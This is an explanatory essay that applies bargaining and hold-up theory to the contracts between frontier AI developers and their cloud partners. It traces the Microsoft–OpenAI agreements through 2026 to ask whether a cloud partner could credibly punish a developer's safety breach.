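# Mutual dependence between frontier AI developers and their cloud and distribution partners

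## What cloud companies and AI developers give each other, and when a threat to leave is believable

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop the large AI models behind the assistants ChatGPT and Claude. These models need data centres full of specialised processors. Both companies rent much of that capacity from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, whose cloud businesses rent out computers over the internet. The three cloud companies also sell the developers' models to their own customers, have invested billions of dollars in the developers, and make AI models of their own.

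Both developers have published rules about the tests a powerful model must pass and the safeguards it must have before release. A developer commits a safety breach when it departs from those rules or when its safeguards fail in a serious way. Courts and regulators move slowly, but a cloud company could in principle cut a developer off from its machines within days, so it is an obvious candidate to punish a breach. However, it would lose a very large customer by doing so, and probably a good part of an investment. There is a fairly old body of theory on whether such a threat is believable, most of it about house sales, printing presses and car bodies.

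### Four roles and one payment

One company can hold four roles toward a developer at the same time. As a cloud partner, it rents out the machines on which the developer trains its models and runs them for users. It is often also a distribution partner, selling the developer's models to its own customers or building them into its own products. As an investor, it owns part of the developer or holds a claim that can turn into ownership. As a competitor, it sells models that do the same work. Google, for example, is an investor in Anthropic and sells its own Gemini models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude.

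A cloud company can profit from both reselling a model and hosting it, as this example with invented figures shows. An insurance company that already keeps its records on a cloud company's machines switches on a model to summarise claims. It uses its existing account, so it doesn't have to approve a new supplier or sign a new contract. Its bill that month includes $100 for the model. The cloud company keeps $20 as its sales fee and passes $80 to the developer, which pays back $50 in rent for the machines that run the model. Power and wear on the machines cost the cloud company $35, so it makes a profit of $35, with $20 from reselling and $15 from hosting.

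The cloud company also gains as an investor. If investors value the developer at 20 times its yearly revenue and the cloud company owns a tenth of it, a customer who brings the developer $80 a year adds $1,600 to the developer's value and $160 to the cloud company's stake. That paper gain is more than four years of profit from reselling and hosting. But if the insurer had picked the cloud company's own model at the same price and running cost, the cloud company would have kept $65 of the $100, before the cost of developing that model. The cloud company therefore has reasons both to promote the developer's product and to steer customers away from it.

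### The contract terms

The agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic combine a small set of terms in different proportions.

For the cloud company, the central contract term is the minimum commitment, a sum the developer must pay over the life of the contract whether or not it uses the capacity. The cloud company can plan around this commitment and borrow against it. A cloud company's backlog is revenue it has under contract but has not yet earned, which company filings list as "remaining performance obligations". Exclusive hosting means that a developer's models may run, or be sold, on only one company's cloud. Custom chips are AI processors that a cloud company designs for itself, such as Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU. They affect the balance of power because a developer that has written its software for one company's chips must rework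 it before moving, and the chips' owner has fewer other potential customers for them than it would for standard processors.

A revenue share is a fixed percentage of sales that one partner pays the other. The $20 in the insurer's bill is an example. A developer can also owe a share on sales it makes itself, so the partner earns money from customers it has never dealt with. An intellectual property (IP) licence gives a partner the right to use the developer's models and products itself. A partner whose licence outlasts the rest of the agreement can leave and keep using the technology, at least for a time. Without such a licence, a partner that leaves has to replace every product that depends on the developer's models.

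Investors sometimes buy shares and sometimes buy a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares of the borrower. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, treats debt and shares as ways of controlling a company as well as funding it. A lender relies on fixed payments and on a claim to assets that it can sell if the borrower defaults, so lending suits assets that other users would want. Someone who funds specialised assets can recover little from a sale, so they ask for shares instead, with a board that can replace the managers, set their pay and review big investments in advance. In this textbook bargain, investors get control in return for being paid last. A cloud company that holds notes or non-voting shares has accepted much of the risk without getting the control.

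Each side also has an outside option, the best arrangement it could make if the partnership ended. For a developer this is usually another cloud with enough spare machines, and for the cloud company it is another customer to rent its machines and another model good enough to sell.

### Five sanctions

A partner that objects to a developer's conduct can do a good deal short of ending the relationship. From mildest to hardest:

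1. Delay a launch. The partner keeps a new model out of its own catalogue until the developer has repaired a fault or finished a test. The older models stay on sale.
2. Limit a model. The partner sells it only to customers it has checked, or with its riskiest functions switched off, or with a cap on how much any one customer can use.
3. Withhold funding. Where the partner has promised its investment in instalments, it does not pay the next one.
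4. Stop reselling. The model disappears from the partner's catalogue and products, and customers must buy it elsewhere.
5. Stop hosting. The developer loses the machines themselves, and with them its ability to serve its own direct customers, unless another cloud has room.

Dropping a developer means ending its funding, resale or hosting. Delaying or limiting a model affects only that model and doesn't end the partnership.

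The list ranks the sanctions by how much they harm the developer, but their cost to the partner does not rise in the same order. Refusing an instalment saves the partner cash immediately, though it may lower the value of the shares it already holds. Ending resale costs a partner a lot if its customers came for that model, but little if it has a good model of its own. A partner that stops hosting without a contractual right to do so may also owe damages.

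### When leaving pays

A threat is credible when the other side expects the threatener to carry it out, because carrying it out would cost the threatener less than letting the matter pass. For a cloud company the cost of leaving, L, has one part for each way it makes money from the developer, plus one for its own dependence on the model:

L = (lost hosting profit − what the freed capacity earns elsewhere) + lost resale fees and revenue share + fall in the value of the stake + cost of replacing the model in the partner's own products

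The partner weighs this against H, the harm it expects if it stays and does nothing. H covers lawsuits, penalties, lost customers, and the damage if the developer's next failure happens on the partner's machines. It is an expected value, so a one-in-five chance of losing $25 billion counts as $5 billion. H includes only future harm, because money the partner has already lost through a breach is gone whether it leaves or stays. H therefore tends to be smaller than public anger after an incident would suggest.

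A threat to leave is believable only if H exceeds L. The developer complies only if the probability of the sanction, multiplied by the loss it would cause the developer, is greater than the cost of complying. The example below uses invented round numbers, in billions of dollars. For the full exit, L consists of $12 billion in hosting profit ($20 billion lost, less $8 billion from new tenants), $5 billion in lost resale fees, a $9 billion fall in the value of the stake, and $4 billion to replace the model.

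| Invented figures, $ billion | Full exit | One-quarter delay of a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's loss from acting (L) | 30 | 1 |
| Harm expected from doing nothing (H) | 5 | 5 |
| Does acting pay the partner? | No | Yes |
| Developer's loss if the partner acts | 60 | 6 |
| Probability the developer puts on it | 2% | 90% |
| Developer's expected loss | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Developer's cost of complying | 4 | 4 |
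| Does the developer comply? | No | Yes |

Exit would hurt the developer ten times as much as the delay, but the developer can ignore the threat of exit. The threat of delay is believable, assuming the delay gives the developer time to repair the fault and so averts the harm. With L at 1 and H at 5, the delay only has to avert more than a fifth of the expected harm to be worthwhile.

In the failing case, the threat can still have some influence on the developer, even though the partner would lose by carrying it out. A developer facing a loss of 60 and a compliance cost of 4 should give way if it thinks the chance of exit is above one in fifteen. It cannot see the partner's books, so it may misjudge L or H, or fear that an angry board will leave without weighing them. H can also change. If a developer's model helped someone cause a disaster and courts held the host liable, the harm from staying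 could exceed 30, and the partner would then leave without having made any threat.

### Threats that would hurt the threatener

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), an economist's study of house buyers, unions and governments, gives the standard account of such threats. Some threats only tell the other side what the threatener would have reason to do anyway, as when a shop says it will match a rival's price cut. The delay in the example is a threat of this kind. Other threats are to do something the threatener would have no reason to do, before the event or after it, and they work only through the prospect of harm to both sides. Full exit is a threat of this second kind. Once the developer has committed the breach, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would only add another loss to the one the breach caused.

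Schelling's answer is that the threatener must commit itself in advance, so that backing down would leave it worse off than carrying out the threat. His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller, seeing the bet, has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. A cloud company could try something similar by promising a government customer, with a heavy penalty for breaking the promise, that it will host no model whose developer has failed a stated test. But Schelling points out that the third party can agree to release the person who made the bet, so the commitment may only add a negotiation with the third party. In the cloud case, the government customer might well want the model back too, and so agree to waive the penalty.

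Reputation can also make a threat believable. Someone who expects many later disputes may carry out a costly threat now so that others will believe the next one. This adds the future value of being believed to H. That value would have to exceed $25 billion to make the exit threat in the example believable, which seems a lot to pay for a reputation that would matter with only a handful of large developers.

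Vague conditions weaken a threat further. If a partner threatens to act when a developer crosses an undefined limit, both sides will have the same interest, when the moment comes, in deciding that the developer has not crossed it. Schelling's example is the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. The plan was not plausible because the agency had not set the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A clause that lets a partner suspend a developer for "irresponsible" conduct has the same defect. A clause that applies when a developer releases a model without publishing a named test report is much easier to believe, though it may miss a worse failure by a developer that did publish the report.

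Schelling recommends dividing a threat into a series of smaller ones. A recipient of foreign aid may not take seriously a threat to end it altogether, because that would also be very painful for the donor. A threat to reduce aid slightly for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it, the first few reductions will remove the doubt with little harm. He remarks that a landlord can remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening eviction. He also notes that the side making the threat may be embarrassed by the other's collapse but not by its discomfort, which fits the position of a cloud company that owns part of the AI developer it hosts fairly well.

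This works only if both the offence and the punishment can be divided into small steps. A developer can use the same tactic. If its partner has only one very large sanction, the developer can loosen its safety practice a little at a time and never take a step large enough to trigger it. Small penalties that increase gradually are the remedy for that as well.

### How the cost of leaving grows after signing

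L is small just before the contract is signed and can be very large a few years later. Williamson calls this change the Fundamental Transformation. Many suppliers may bid at the outset, but once the winner has made long-lived investments that suit one customer, rivals can no longer compete on equal terms and the two parties depend on each other. He argues that the cause is how hard the assets are to redeploy, not their size or durability. A data centre of standard processors can be re-let quickly when computing capacity is short, but one full of custom chips laid out for a single developer's training runs may not be.

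Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give a numerical example of this exposure. The owner of a printing press rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in operating costs and $4,000 for the purchase price spread over time. A second publisher would pay no more than $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can plead hard times and push the rent down almost to $3,500, taking nearly $2,000 a day from the owner, who will still do better to accept than to switch. Economists call this hold-up, a term that Klein, Crawford and Alchian credit to Victor Goldberg. The sum at risk depends on what the next-best customer would pay, as does the term in L for what freed capacity earns elsewhere.

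The press owner has leverage too. If the publisher cannot find another press in time, the owner can demand more than $5,500 by claiming breakdowns or high maintenance costs, which are hard to disprove in court. He can even threaten to remove the press in breach of contract. Klein and colleagues regard that threat as credible, although illegal, because even a very short interruption costs a newspaper so much. This weakens the more pessimistic reading of the exit threat, because a cloud company can hurt a developer without leaving for good. A week without machines would seriously harm a firm that serves its customers every minute. The cloud company's own loss over that week might be modest, unless its other customers conclude that it could cut them off in a dispute too.

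Courts play a limited part because no contract can cover every contingency and enforcement is slow and expensive. Firms therefore rely heavily on the prospect of future business to deter cheating. According to Klein and colleagues, this works only if the partner who might cheat expects gains from continued dealing whose present value exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. A cloud company could create such gains by renting to a developer below the market price. The discount would give the developer more to lose, but it would also lower the cloud company's own L, since it comes out of the hosting profit. This deterrent fails when both sides know which period is the last, because no later business is at stake. Each can foresee this and start to distrust the other earlier. A developer whose hosting contract is running out, and who has already signed with another cloud, has little reason to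 fear non-renewal.

Their most instructive case is General Motors and Fisher Body. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year agreement to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher, which had to invest in special stamping machines to make them. The exclusivity protected Fisher, since General Motors could no longer threaten to buy elsewhere once the machines were in place. But it exposed General Motors to overcharging, so the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%, forbade Fisher to charge it more than other car makers paid for similar bodies, and sent disputes to arbitration. Demand then shifted sharply toward closed bodies. General Motors thought the price too high and wanted Fisher to build plants next to its own. Fisher refused, and neither the contract nor the 60% stake General Motors had held since 1919 was enough to make it comply, evidently because the Fisher brothers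 had kept control. By 1924 General Motors found the relationship intolerable, and in 1926 it bought the rest of the company. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, returned to the case a decade later and still centred his analysis on the hold-up problem.

### Hostages, and dependence in both directions

Mutual exposure can also help hold a partnership together. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, observes that commitments and threats both appear mainly where someone has made an irreversible, specialised investment. He distinguishes credible threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage over a rival, from credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship. In such a commitment, each side gives the other what Williamson calls a hostage, something of value that it will lose if the relationship breaks down. A cloud company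 gives a hostage when it builds data centres for one developer, and a developer gives one when it signs a minimum commitment or rewrites its software for its partner's chips.

Hostages help trade in several ways. The survey *Commitments by Hostage Posting* models one person deciding whether to trust another, and shows that a pledge from the second can commit him to behave well and so persuade the first to trust him. It then considers pledges that compensate the injured party and pledges that signal what sort of partner someone is. But a hostage disciplines the one who gave it only if the holder would really make him lose it. If the holder would suffer as well, the earlier argument about L and H applies again. Hostages also protect the relationship regardless of what the partners do within it. Two companies that have each sunk billions into a joint venture have strong reasons not to cheat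 each other, and equally strong reasons to overlook a lapse that harms outsiders.

The sociology paper *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) argues that power belongs to a relation, never to a single person or group. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account what B would give up by switching. Two parties can therefore be equally dependent at a low level, like casual acquaintances, or at a very high one. Emerson argues that equal dependence does not cancel the power, since each may still exert "profound control over the other".

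Whether a threat to leave is believable depends on whether both sides rely heavily on each other or one relies much more than the other. In another invented example, H is still 5 and the cost of complying is still 4.

- If the developer would lose 60 and the partner 30, dependence is high on both sides. Emerson would give the partner the advantage, since it has less to lose. Its exit is still not worth carrying out, because what counts for that is 30 against 5, and the developer's larger loss does not enter the partner's sum.
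- If the developer would lose 60 and the partner only 2, as with a small firm among thousands of tenants, the dependence is lopsided in the partner's favour. Exit pays the partner, and the developer knows it.
- If the partner would lose 30 and the developer only 3, because other clouds stand ready to take it, the dependence is lopsided the other way. Even a certain exit would not move the developer, which saves money by letting the partner go.

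The cloud company's wealth does not enter these comparisons. A firm with enormous profits could absorb a loss of 30, but that gives it no reason to take one. Schelling likewise argues that financial resources and the ability to withstand losses are not always an advantage in bargaining.

Unequal dependence tends not to last. Emerson lists four changes that would restore balance, and they apply fairly directly to a developer facing a dominant cloud company. First, the developer can need less of what its partner sells, for instance by making its models cheaper to run. Second, it can find other suppliers. Third, the partner can come to want the developer's product more, as happens when it builds a model into its office software. Fourth, the partner can lose its other sources of good models. An exclusive hosting clause hinders the second change, so a developer that wants protection from its partner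 should try to remove the clause early. The third and fourth changes both raise the partner's L, and the partner can bring about the third on its own through an ordinary product decision, without anyone involved thinking of it as giving up a sanction.

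## Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has been OpenAI's main cloud partner since July 2019, when it invested $1 billion in OpenAI, then a small research organisation under a non-profit board. In return, OpenAI made Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, its exclusive host, so OpenAI paid much of the money back to Microsoft for computing.

Microsoft later promised a total of $13 billion and had paid $11.6 billion of it by 30 September 2025, according to the company filing cited in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. With only $1.4 billion left to pay, Microsoft could put very little pressure on OpenAI by withholding an instalment. Its influence came from hosting, its licence and a set of exclusive rights, and it has given up most of those rights since the start of 2025.

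### The first exception to exclusive hosting

Exclusive hosting became a problem as OpenAI's need for computing capacity grew. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that Microsoft could not keep up, according to Windows Central. In January 2025 the companies replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025), which generally means that OpenAI could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined the business. Microsoft also said that it had approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity, mainly for research and training, so OpenAI evidently needed its consent. Microsoft announced the change on the same day that OpenAI's Stargate project was announced, a very large data-centre project that OpenAI was starting with other companies.

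The rest of the contract, which ran until 2030, stayed in place. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, such as its assistant Copilot, and each company paid the other a share of certain revenues. OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to its models, ran only on Azure. A business could buy access from OpenAI or from Microsoft, but the models ran on Microsoft's machines either way. Microsoft had therefore given up some control over where OpenAI trained its models but still controlled where OpenAI served business customers.

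### The clause about artificial general intelligence

Under an unusual clause, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology lasted only until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that matches or exceeds human intelligence across a wide range of tasks. Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare that this had happened, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The same board had dismissed and reinstated Altman in 2023. The clause reflected the idea, important to OpenAI's non-profit mission, that AGI would need a different form of governance, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

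In practice, the clause gave OpenAI a threat against Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access to the newest models by declaring AGI, without breaking the contract. The vagueness of "AGI" strengthened the threat, since OpenAI judged whether the condition was met and stood to escape its obligations if it was. Schelling thought that vague conditions weaken a threat because neither side wants to find them met, but here only Microsoft would have wanted to avoid that finding. Carrying out the threat would have hurt OpenAI too, since Microsoft supplied most of its machines and would very probably have sued. But Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI and built the models into its office software, so it could not dismiss the possibility.

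### The October 2025 agreement

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement as part of a recapitalisation, which reorganised OpenAI's ownership. With Microsoft's support, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft ended up with a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion (OpenAI, 2025). At that price, the whole company was worth $500 billion, and Microsoft's stake was worth more than eleven times what it had paid in. Competition regulators have taken an interest in how much control such a stake brings.

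Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity, in effect in exchange for OpenAI's commitment to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. The companies did not announce how many years the commitment covers or what OpenAI would owe if it bought less. OpenAI could now rent training capacity from any provider, but its API stayed exclusive to Azure until AGI, except that OpenAI could serve American national security customers through any cloud. It could also develop products with other companies, but any offered through an API had to run on Azure.

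The new terms divided Microsoft's IP licence into two parts. Its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, would end in 2030 or when AGI arrived, whichever came first. Research also includes models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. It excludes a model's architecture, its weights (the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour), and the code for running and adjusting it. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these, which are roughly what a company would need to run a model on its own machines without the developer's help.

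OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. Some press accounts, including The Next Web's, say Microsoft had to judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but this doesn't match the terms OpenAI published. Those terms removed most of OpenAI's threat, because its board could no longer act alone and a confirmed declaration would no longer end Microsoft's licence to models and products. A declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, the revenue share and the access to research methods, each worth a great deal of money.

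### Amazon's investment and the threat to sue

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. It also made AWS the only outside cloud company that could distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business customers. At the time, Microsoft still held the exclusive rights to OpenAI's API.

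Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement the same day, 27 February. They wrote that the Amazon deal did not change the terms they had agreed in October, and that their agreements had "always contemplated" such collaborations. Azure would remain the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, including for requests that came through Amazon. A stateless service treats each request as new, so the customer must resend anything the model needs to remember. Frontier would also stay on Azure, though AWS was to sell it, and Microsoft would keep receiving its share of OpenAI's revenue from sales through other clouds.

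That was awkward for Amazon, which would have invested up to $50 billion and then sent customers to a rival's machines. The wording also left a gap. An AI system that works on a task for several days has to keep a record of what it has done, so a service built around it need not be stateless. Microsoft and Amazon could easily read the clause differently.

Microsoft was apparently less relaxed in private. According to Quartz, citing a Reuters account of Financial Times reporting, Microsoft considered suing both Amazon and OpenAI because some people inside the company thought the deal infringed its exclusive rights. The companies renegotiated instead. The report is third-hand but plausible, because a threat to sue is much more credible than a threat to leave the partnership. Microsoft had a written clause to support its case, and it would have continued to host OpenAI and collect its revenue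 share during the lawsuit. Suing would mostly have meant legal fees and ill feeling, and the exclusivity at stake was probably worth far more.

OpenAI had its own reasons to reopen the contract. In an internal memo that April, its head of revenue, Denise Dresser, wrote that the original terms had limited the company's reach among business customers, Quartz reported, citing CNBC. She also described demand since the Amazon deal as "frankly staggering", according to Windows Central.

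### The amended agreement of April 2026

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same list of changes on 27 April 2026.

| Term | Under the October 2025 agreement | From 27 April 2026 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, non-exclusive | OpenAI, which can license others |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API on Azure only, with small exceptions | All products on any cloud | OpenAI, Amazon, Google and other clouds |
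| Launch of new products | API products on Azure | First on Azure, with an exception | OpenAI, though Microsoft keeps a head start |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None | Microsoft |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel verified AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap | Both: a ceiling for OpenAI, an end to the AGI risk for Microsoft |

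OpenAI gained most from the first two changes. According to The Next Web, Azure had until then been the only public cloud that offered OpenAI's most capable models directly, and the amendment allowed AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle to offer them too. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI had already signed deals with AWS and Google Cloud. The amendment therefore partly gave Microsoft's permission for something already under way. It also settled the argument over Amazon. Microsoft's shares fell that day by about 1% according to Quartz and about 3% according to The Next Web, so investors seem to have considered the loss of exclusivity modest.

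The Azure-first rule affects the mildest sanction, a delayed launch. OpenAI's products ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". If Microsoft refused to launch a model because it distrusted the safety tests, even though Azure could run it, the exception would not apply under a literal reading of "and". OpenAI might then have to hold the model back everywhere until Microsoft relented. The Next Web paraphrased the rule with "or", which would let OpenAI launch on another cloud the same day. This reading makes better commercial sense, since OpenAI would probably not have accepted a veto over its launches in an agreement meant to free it from Microsoft. If it is correct, OpenAI would lose little beyond its Azure sales of that model.

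Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share when a customer buys an OpenAI model on Azure, whereas the cloud company in the insurer example passed on $80 of each $100. When the customer buys from OpenAI directly, OpenAI keeps most of the money and pays Microsoft a percentage. Each company therefore does better if the customer buys from it, and the two now compete to sell the same product.

OpenAI said only that its own payments would continue at the same percentage. The usual figure of 20% comes from press reports. Quartz attributes it to an unnamed source cited by CNBC, and Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) cites TechCrunch as saying that neither company has confirmed it. The size of the cap is even less certain. Press reports have put it at $38 billion, which is also the size of OpenAI's first AWS contract, but neither company gave a figure in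 April. If the 20% rate and the $38 billion cap are both right, the payments will stop once OpenAI has earned $190 billion of the revenue they apply to.

A cap on OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft makes a short sanction cheaper for Microsoft. If Microsoft delays a model for a quarter, OpenAI sells less and pays less that quarter. But if OpenAI is growing fast enough to reach the cap before 2030, it then keeps paying for longer until it has paid the same total, and Microsoft loses only the benefit of having the money sooner. Without a cap, or if OpenAI never reaches it, Microsoft permanently loses its percentage of every lost sale.

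The payments to 2030 are also now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so they no longer depend on AGI. The Next Web concluded that the AGI clause had been removed entirely. The companies' announcement supports that conclusion for the payments and for the licence to models and products, which has a fixed end date. The companies did not mention the expert panel, which under the October terms could also end Microsoft's access to research methods, so that part of the clause may survive.

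### What Microsoft earns from OpenAI

Microsoft took in $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the three months to 30 September 2026, nearly 11% of its total revenue of $92.3 billion, according to Infobae, citing TechCrunch's reading of Microsoft's quarterly report. It took in $24.1 billion from the agreements in the whole fiscal year that ended in June 2026, so the latest quarter was about two-thirds above that year's quarterly average.

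Microsoft did not separate hosting fees from the revenue share, and a dispute could affect the two differently. If Microsoft stopped hosting OpenAI, it would lose the hosting fees immediately, but OpenAI would still owe it a percentage of sales made elsewhere, unless a court decided that Microsoft had forfeited its right to the money. If all $10 billion were hosting fees, OpenAI would account for 30% of Azure's revenue of $33.2 billion. The true proportion must be lower, since part of the $10 billion is revenue share.

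OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for past business at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. The September balance equals about two months of payments at the latest rate. This debt gives Microsoft a reason to keep OpenAI solvent, and OpenAI would have a reason to withhold the money if Microsoft cut it off.

Microsoft's backlog of future orders stood at $392 billion in September 2025, before it counted the new Azure commitment, and at $625 billion three months later. TechRadar's *We are pushing the frontier across our entire AI stack* put OpenAI's share of the December figure at about 45%, which is about $281 billion. At $40 billion a year, OpenAI would take seven years to use up these orders, and longer if part of the $40 billion is revenue share. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue* reported a total backlog of $677 billion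 at 30 September 2026 but gave no figure for OpenAI. If OpenAI's orders were still $281 billion, its share would be 42%.

Microsoft's large backlog with OpenAI is a risk as well as an asset. Microsoft has to spend on data centres before the revenue arrives, and its capital spending reached $45.2 billion in the September quarter. OpenAI has to grow enormously to pay for what it has ordered. If Microsoft damaged OpenAI's business in a dispute, it would put about two-fifths of its own contracted revenue at risk.

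Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% after the recapitalisation to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September. Microsoft has not explained the change, though new money from other investors would dilute its stake in the same way. The stake is probably the largest part of what Microsoft would lose by leaving. Around the start of 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of $750 billion to $830 billion, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*. At that valuation, 24% would be worth $180 billion to $200 billion. If losing Azure cut OpenAI's value by only a tenth, Microsoft would lose $18 billion to $20 billion, about half the $36.6 billion net profit it reported for the September quarter.

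Microsoft's managers might feel a loss of that kind less than its size suggests, because it would not necessarily appear in reported profits. Under the equity method, the accounting rule that Microsoft applied to OpenAI in 2025, an investor records its share of the other company's profit or loss and does not update the stake to its market price. The resulting gains and losses therefore do not measure what Microsoft could sell its stake for. The stake reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the September 2025 quarter, from which Windows Central inferred a loss of about $11.5 billion at OpenAI. It then raised net income by $7.6 billion in the quarter of the recapitalisation and by $207 million in the September 2026 quarter.

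### What each company could do without the other

Microsoft's alternative to OpenAI's models was weak until recently, partly because of the contract. OpenAI's announcement that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently implies that it previously could not. The October 2025 agreement still limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared, though the limits were far above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of the time. Microsoft had begun public tests of its own language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. The day after the October agreement, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts, "We have to fund our own R&D and model capability", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

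The MAI (Microsoft AI) models have since moved into regular use. Microsoft told investors that its own Maia 200 chips were running both OpenAI's models and MAI models by July 2026. The chips would therefore keep some of their value if OpenAI left, which makes them partly redeployable in Williamson's sense.

Microsoft also sells models from OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic. In September 2025 it began to offer Claude in parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. Two months later it announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reported that the investment added $3.2 billion to Microsoft's earnings in the quarter to June 2026, and described the company as moving to a mix of in-house and third-party models. In July 2026 Microsoft partnered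 with the French developer Mistral to serve customers who want control over where their models run.

If OpenAI's models disappeared from Azure, Microsoft could still sell Claude and would recover part of its loss from customers who switched to it. It is unclear how many customers would stay on Azure, because OpenAI's models are now available on a competing cloud. A business that has built its software around those models might well decide that moving its data is easier than changing its model.

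Microsoft has a good fallback for the machines themselves, at least while computing capacity is scarce. Nadella told analysts in October 2025 that if all the demand came for just one kind of service, "that's really not a long-term business we want to be in", and that he felt better after each deal he had turned down. He wanted fungible capacity, meaning machines that can serve many customers and kinds of work. This policy gives up some income from the largest customer but makes that customer easier to replace. It is hard to reconcile with a backlog in which OpenAI accounted for 45%, but OpenAI has not yet used most of that capacity, and Microsoft could presumably build less of it.

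OpenAI has built up alternatives too. Its contracts with AWS total $138 billion over eight years, compared with the extra $250 billion it promised to spend on Azure. It also has a deal with Google Cloud and buys capacity from Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI processors. Since April it has been able to sell its models through any of these companies that run a model marketplace, as well as train models on their machines.

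These contracts protect OpenAI much better against a gradual separation from Microsoft than against a sudden one, because the suppliers will deliver the capacity over years and have yet to build much of it. If Azure stopped serving OpenAI tomorrow, the other clouds would have to find machines that they had probably already rented to someone else. OpenAI would be in a similar position to the newspaper without a press in Klein and colleagues' example, and would pay a lot to avoid even a week of interruption. Microsoft therefore still has considerable power to hurt OpenAI quickly, though that power shrinks a little each time another supplier opens a data centre for OpenAI.

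### The licence after a quarrel

If a dispute led Microsoft to stop hosting OpenAI in 2027, it would still have a licence to OpenAI's models and products for another five years under the published terms, including the weights and the code that runs them. It could keep selling the models on Azure and using them in Copilot, and it would owe OpenAI nothing from the sales. Microsoft would therefore lose much less resale income, and spend much less on replacing the models in its own products, than a partner without a licence.

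If Microsoft wrongfully cut off OpenAI's computing power, OpenAI would surely argue in court that Microsoft had lost its licence to OpenAI's models. The companies have not published what happens to the licence if one of them breaks the contract. The licence also loses value quickly, because competitors replace their leading models within months, and by 2028 a 2027 model would attract few customers. Microsoft has a right to newer models as well, but it would depend on OpenAI to deliver them and probably on OpenAI's engineers to get them running well. OpenAI could delay both without openly refusing. The licence is worth most in the first year after a break, which is also when Microsoft would need it most.

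This makes a break less costly for Microsoft but much less useful against a safety breach. If the dispute is about a dangerous model, Azure customers would still have that model after Microsoft had stopped hosting OpenAI. Microsoft could also remove the model from its own catalogue, but losing the sales that the licence protects would raise the cost of leaving again. The model would still be available from OpenAI and from any other cloud that sold it.

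Before April 2026, Microsoft could have taken a model away from nearly all of OpenAI's business customers by declining to run it, because almost every request to OpenAI's API ran on Azure, regardless of who had sold the access. It is doubtful that the contract allowed this, and Microsoft would have lost its own sales as well, but no other company had both the machines and the rights to take over the next day. OpenAI removed this exposure to reach customers on AWS, and neither company's account of the change suggests that anyone considered it as a safeguard.

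The licence gives Microsoft some control over its own copy. Because Microsoft runs the model itself, it could in principle add its own filters, test the model before selling it, or sell only to customers it has checked. It would need little cooperation from OpenAI and would lose only some sales. But OpenAI's version would stay on sale elsewhere without those limits, so customers who objected to them could switch.

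### Safety in the published terms

The companies' announcements explicitly link anyone's rights to safety only once, in October 2025, when they extended Microsoft's licence to models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not define the guardrails or name anyone to judge whether they were appropriate. Microsoft included the announcement as an exhibit to a regulatory filing for investors, but the filing added no detail.

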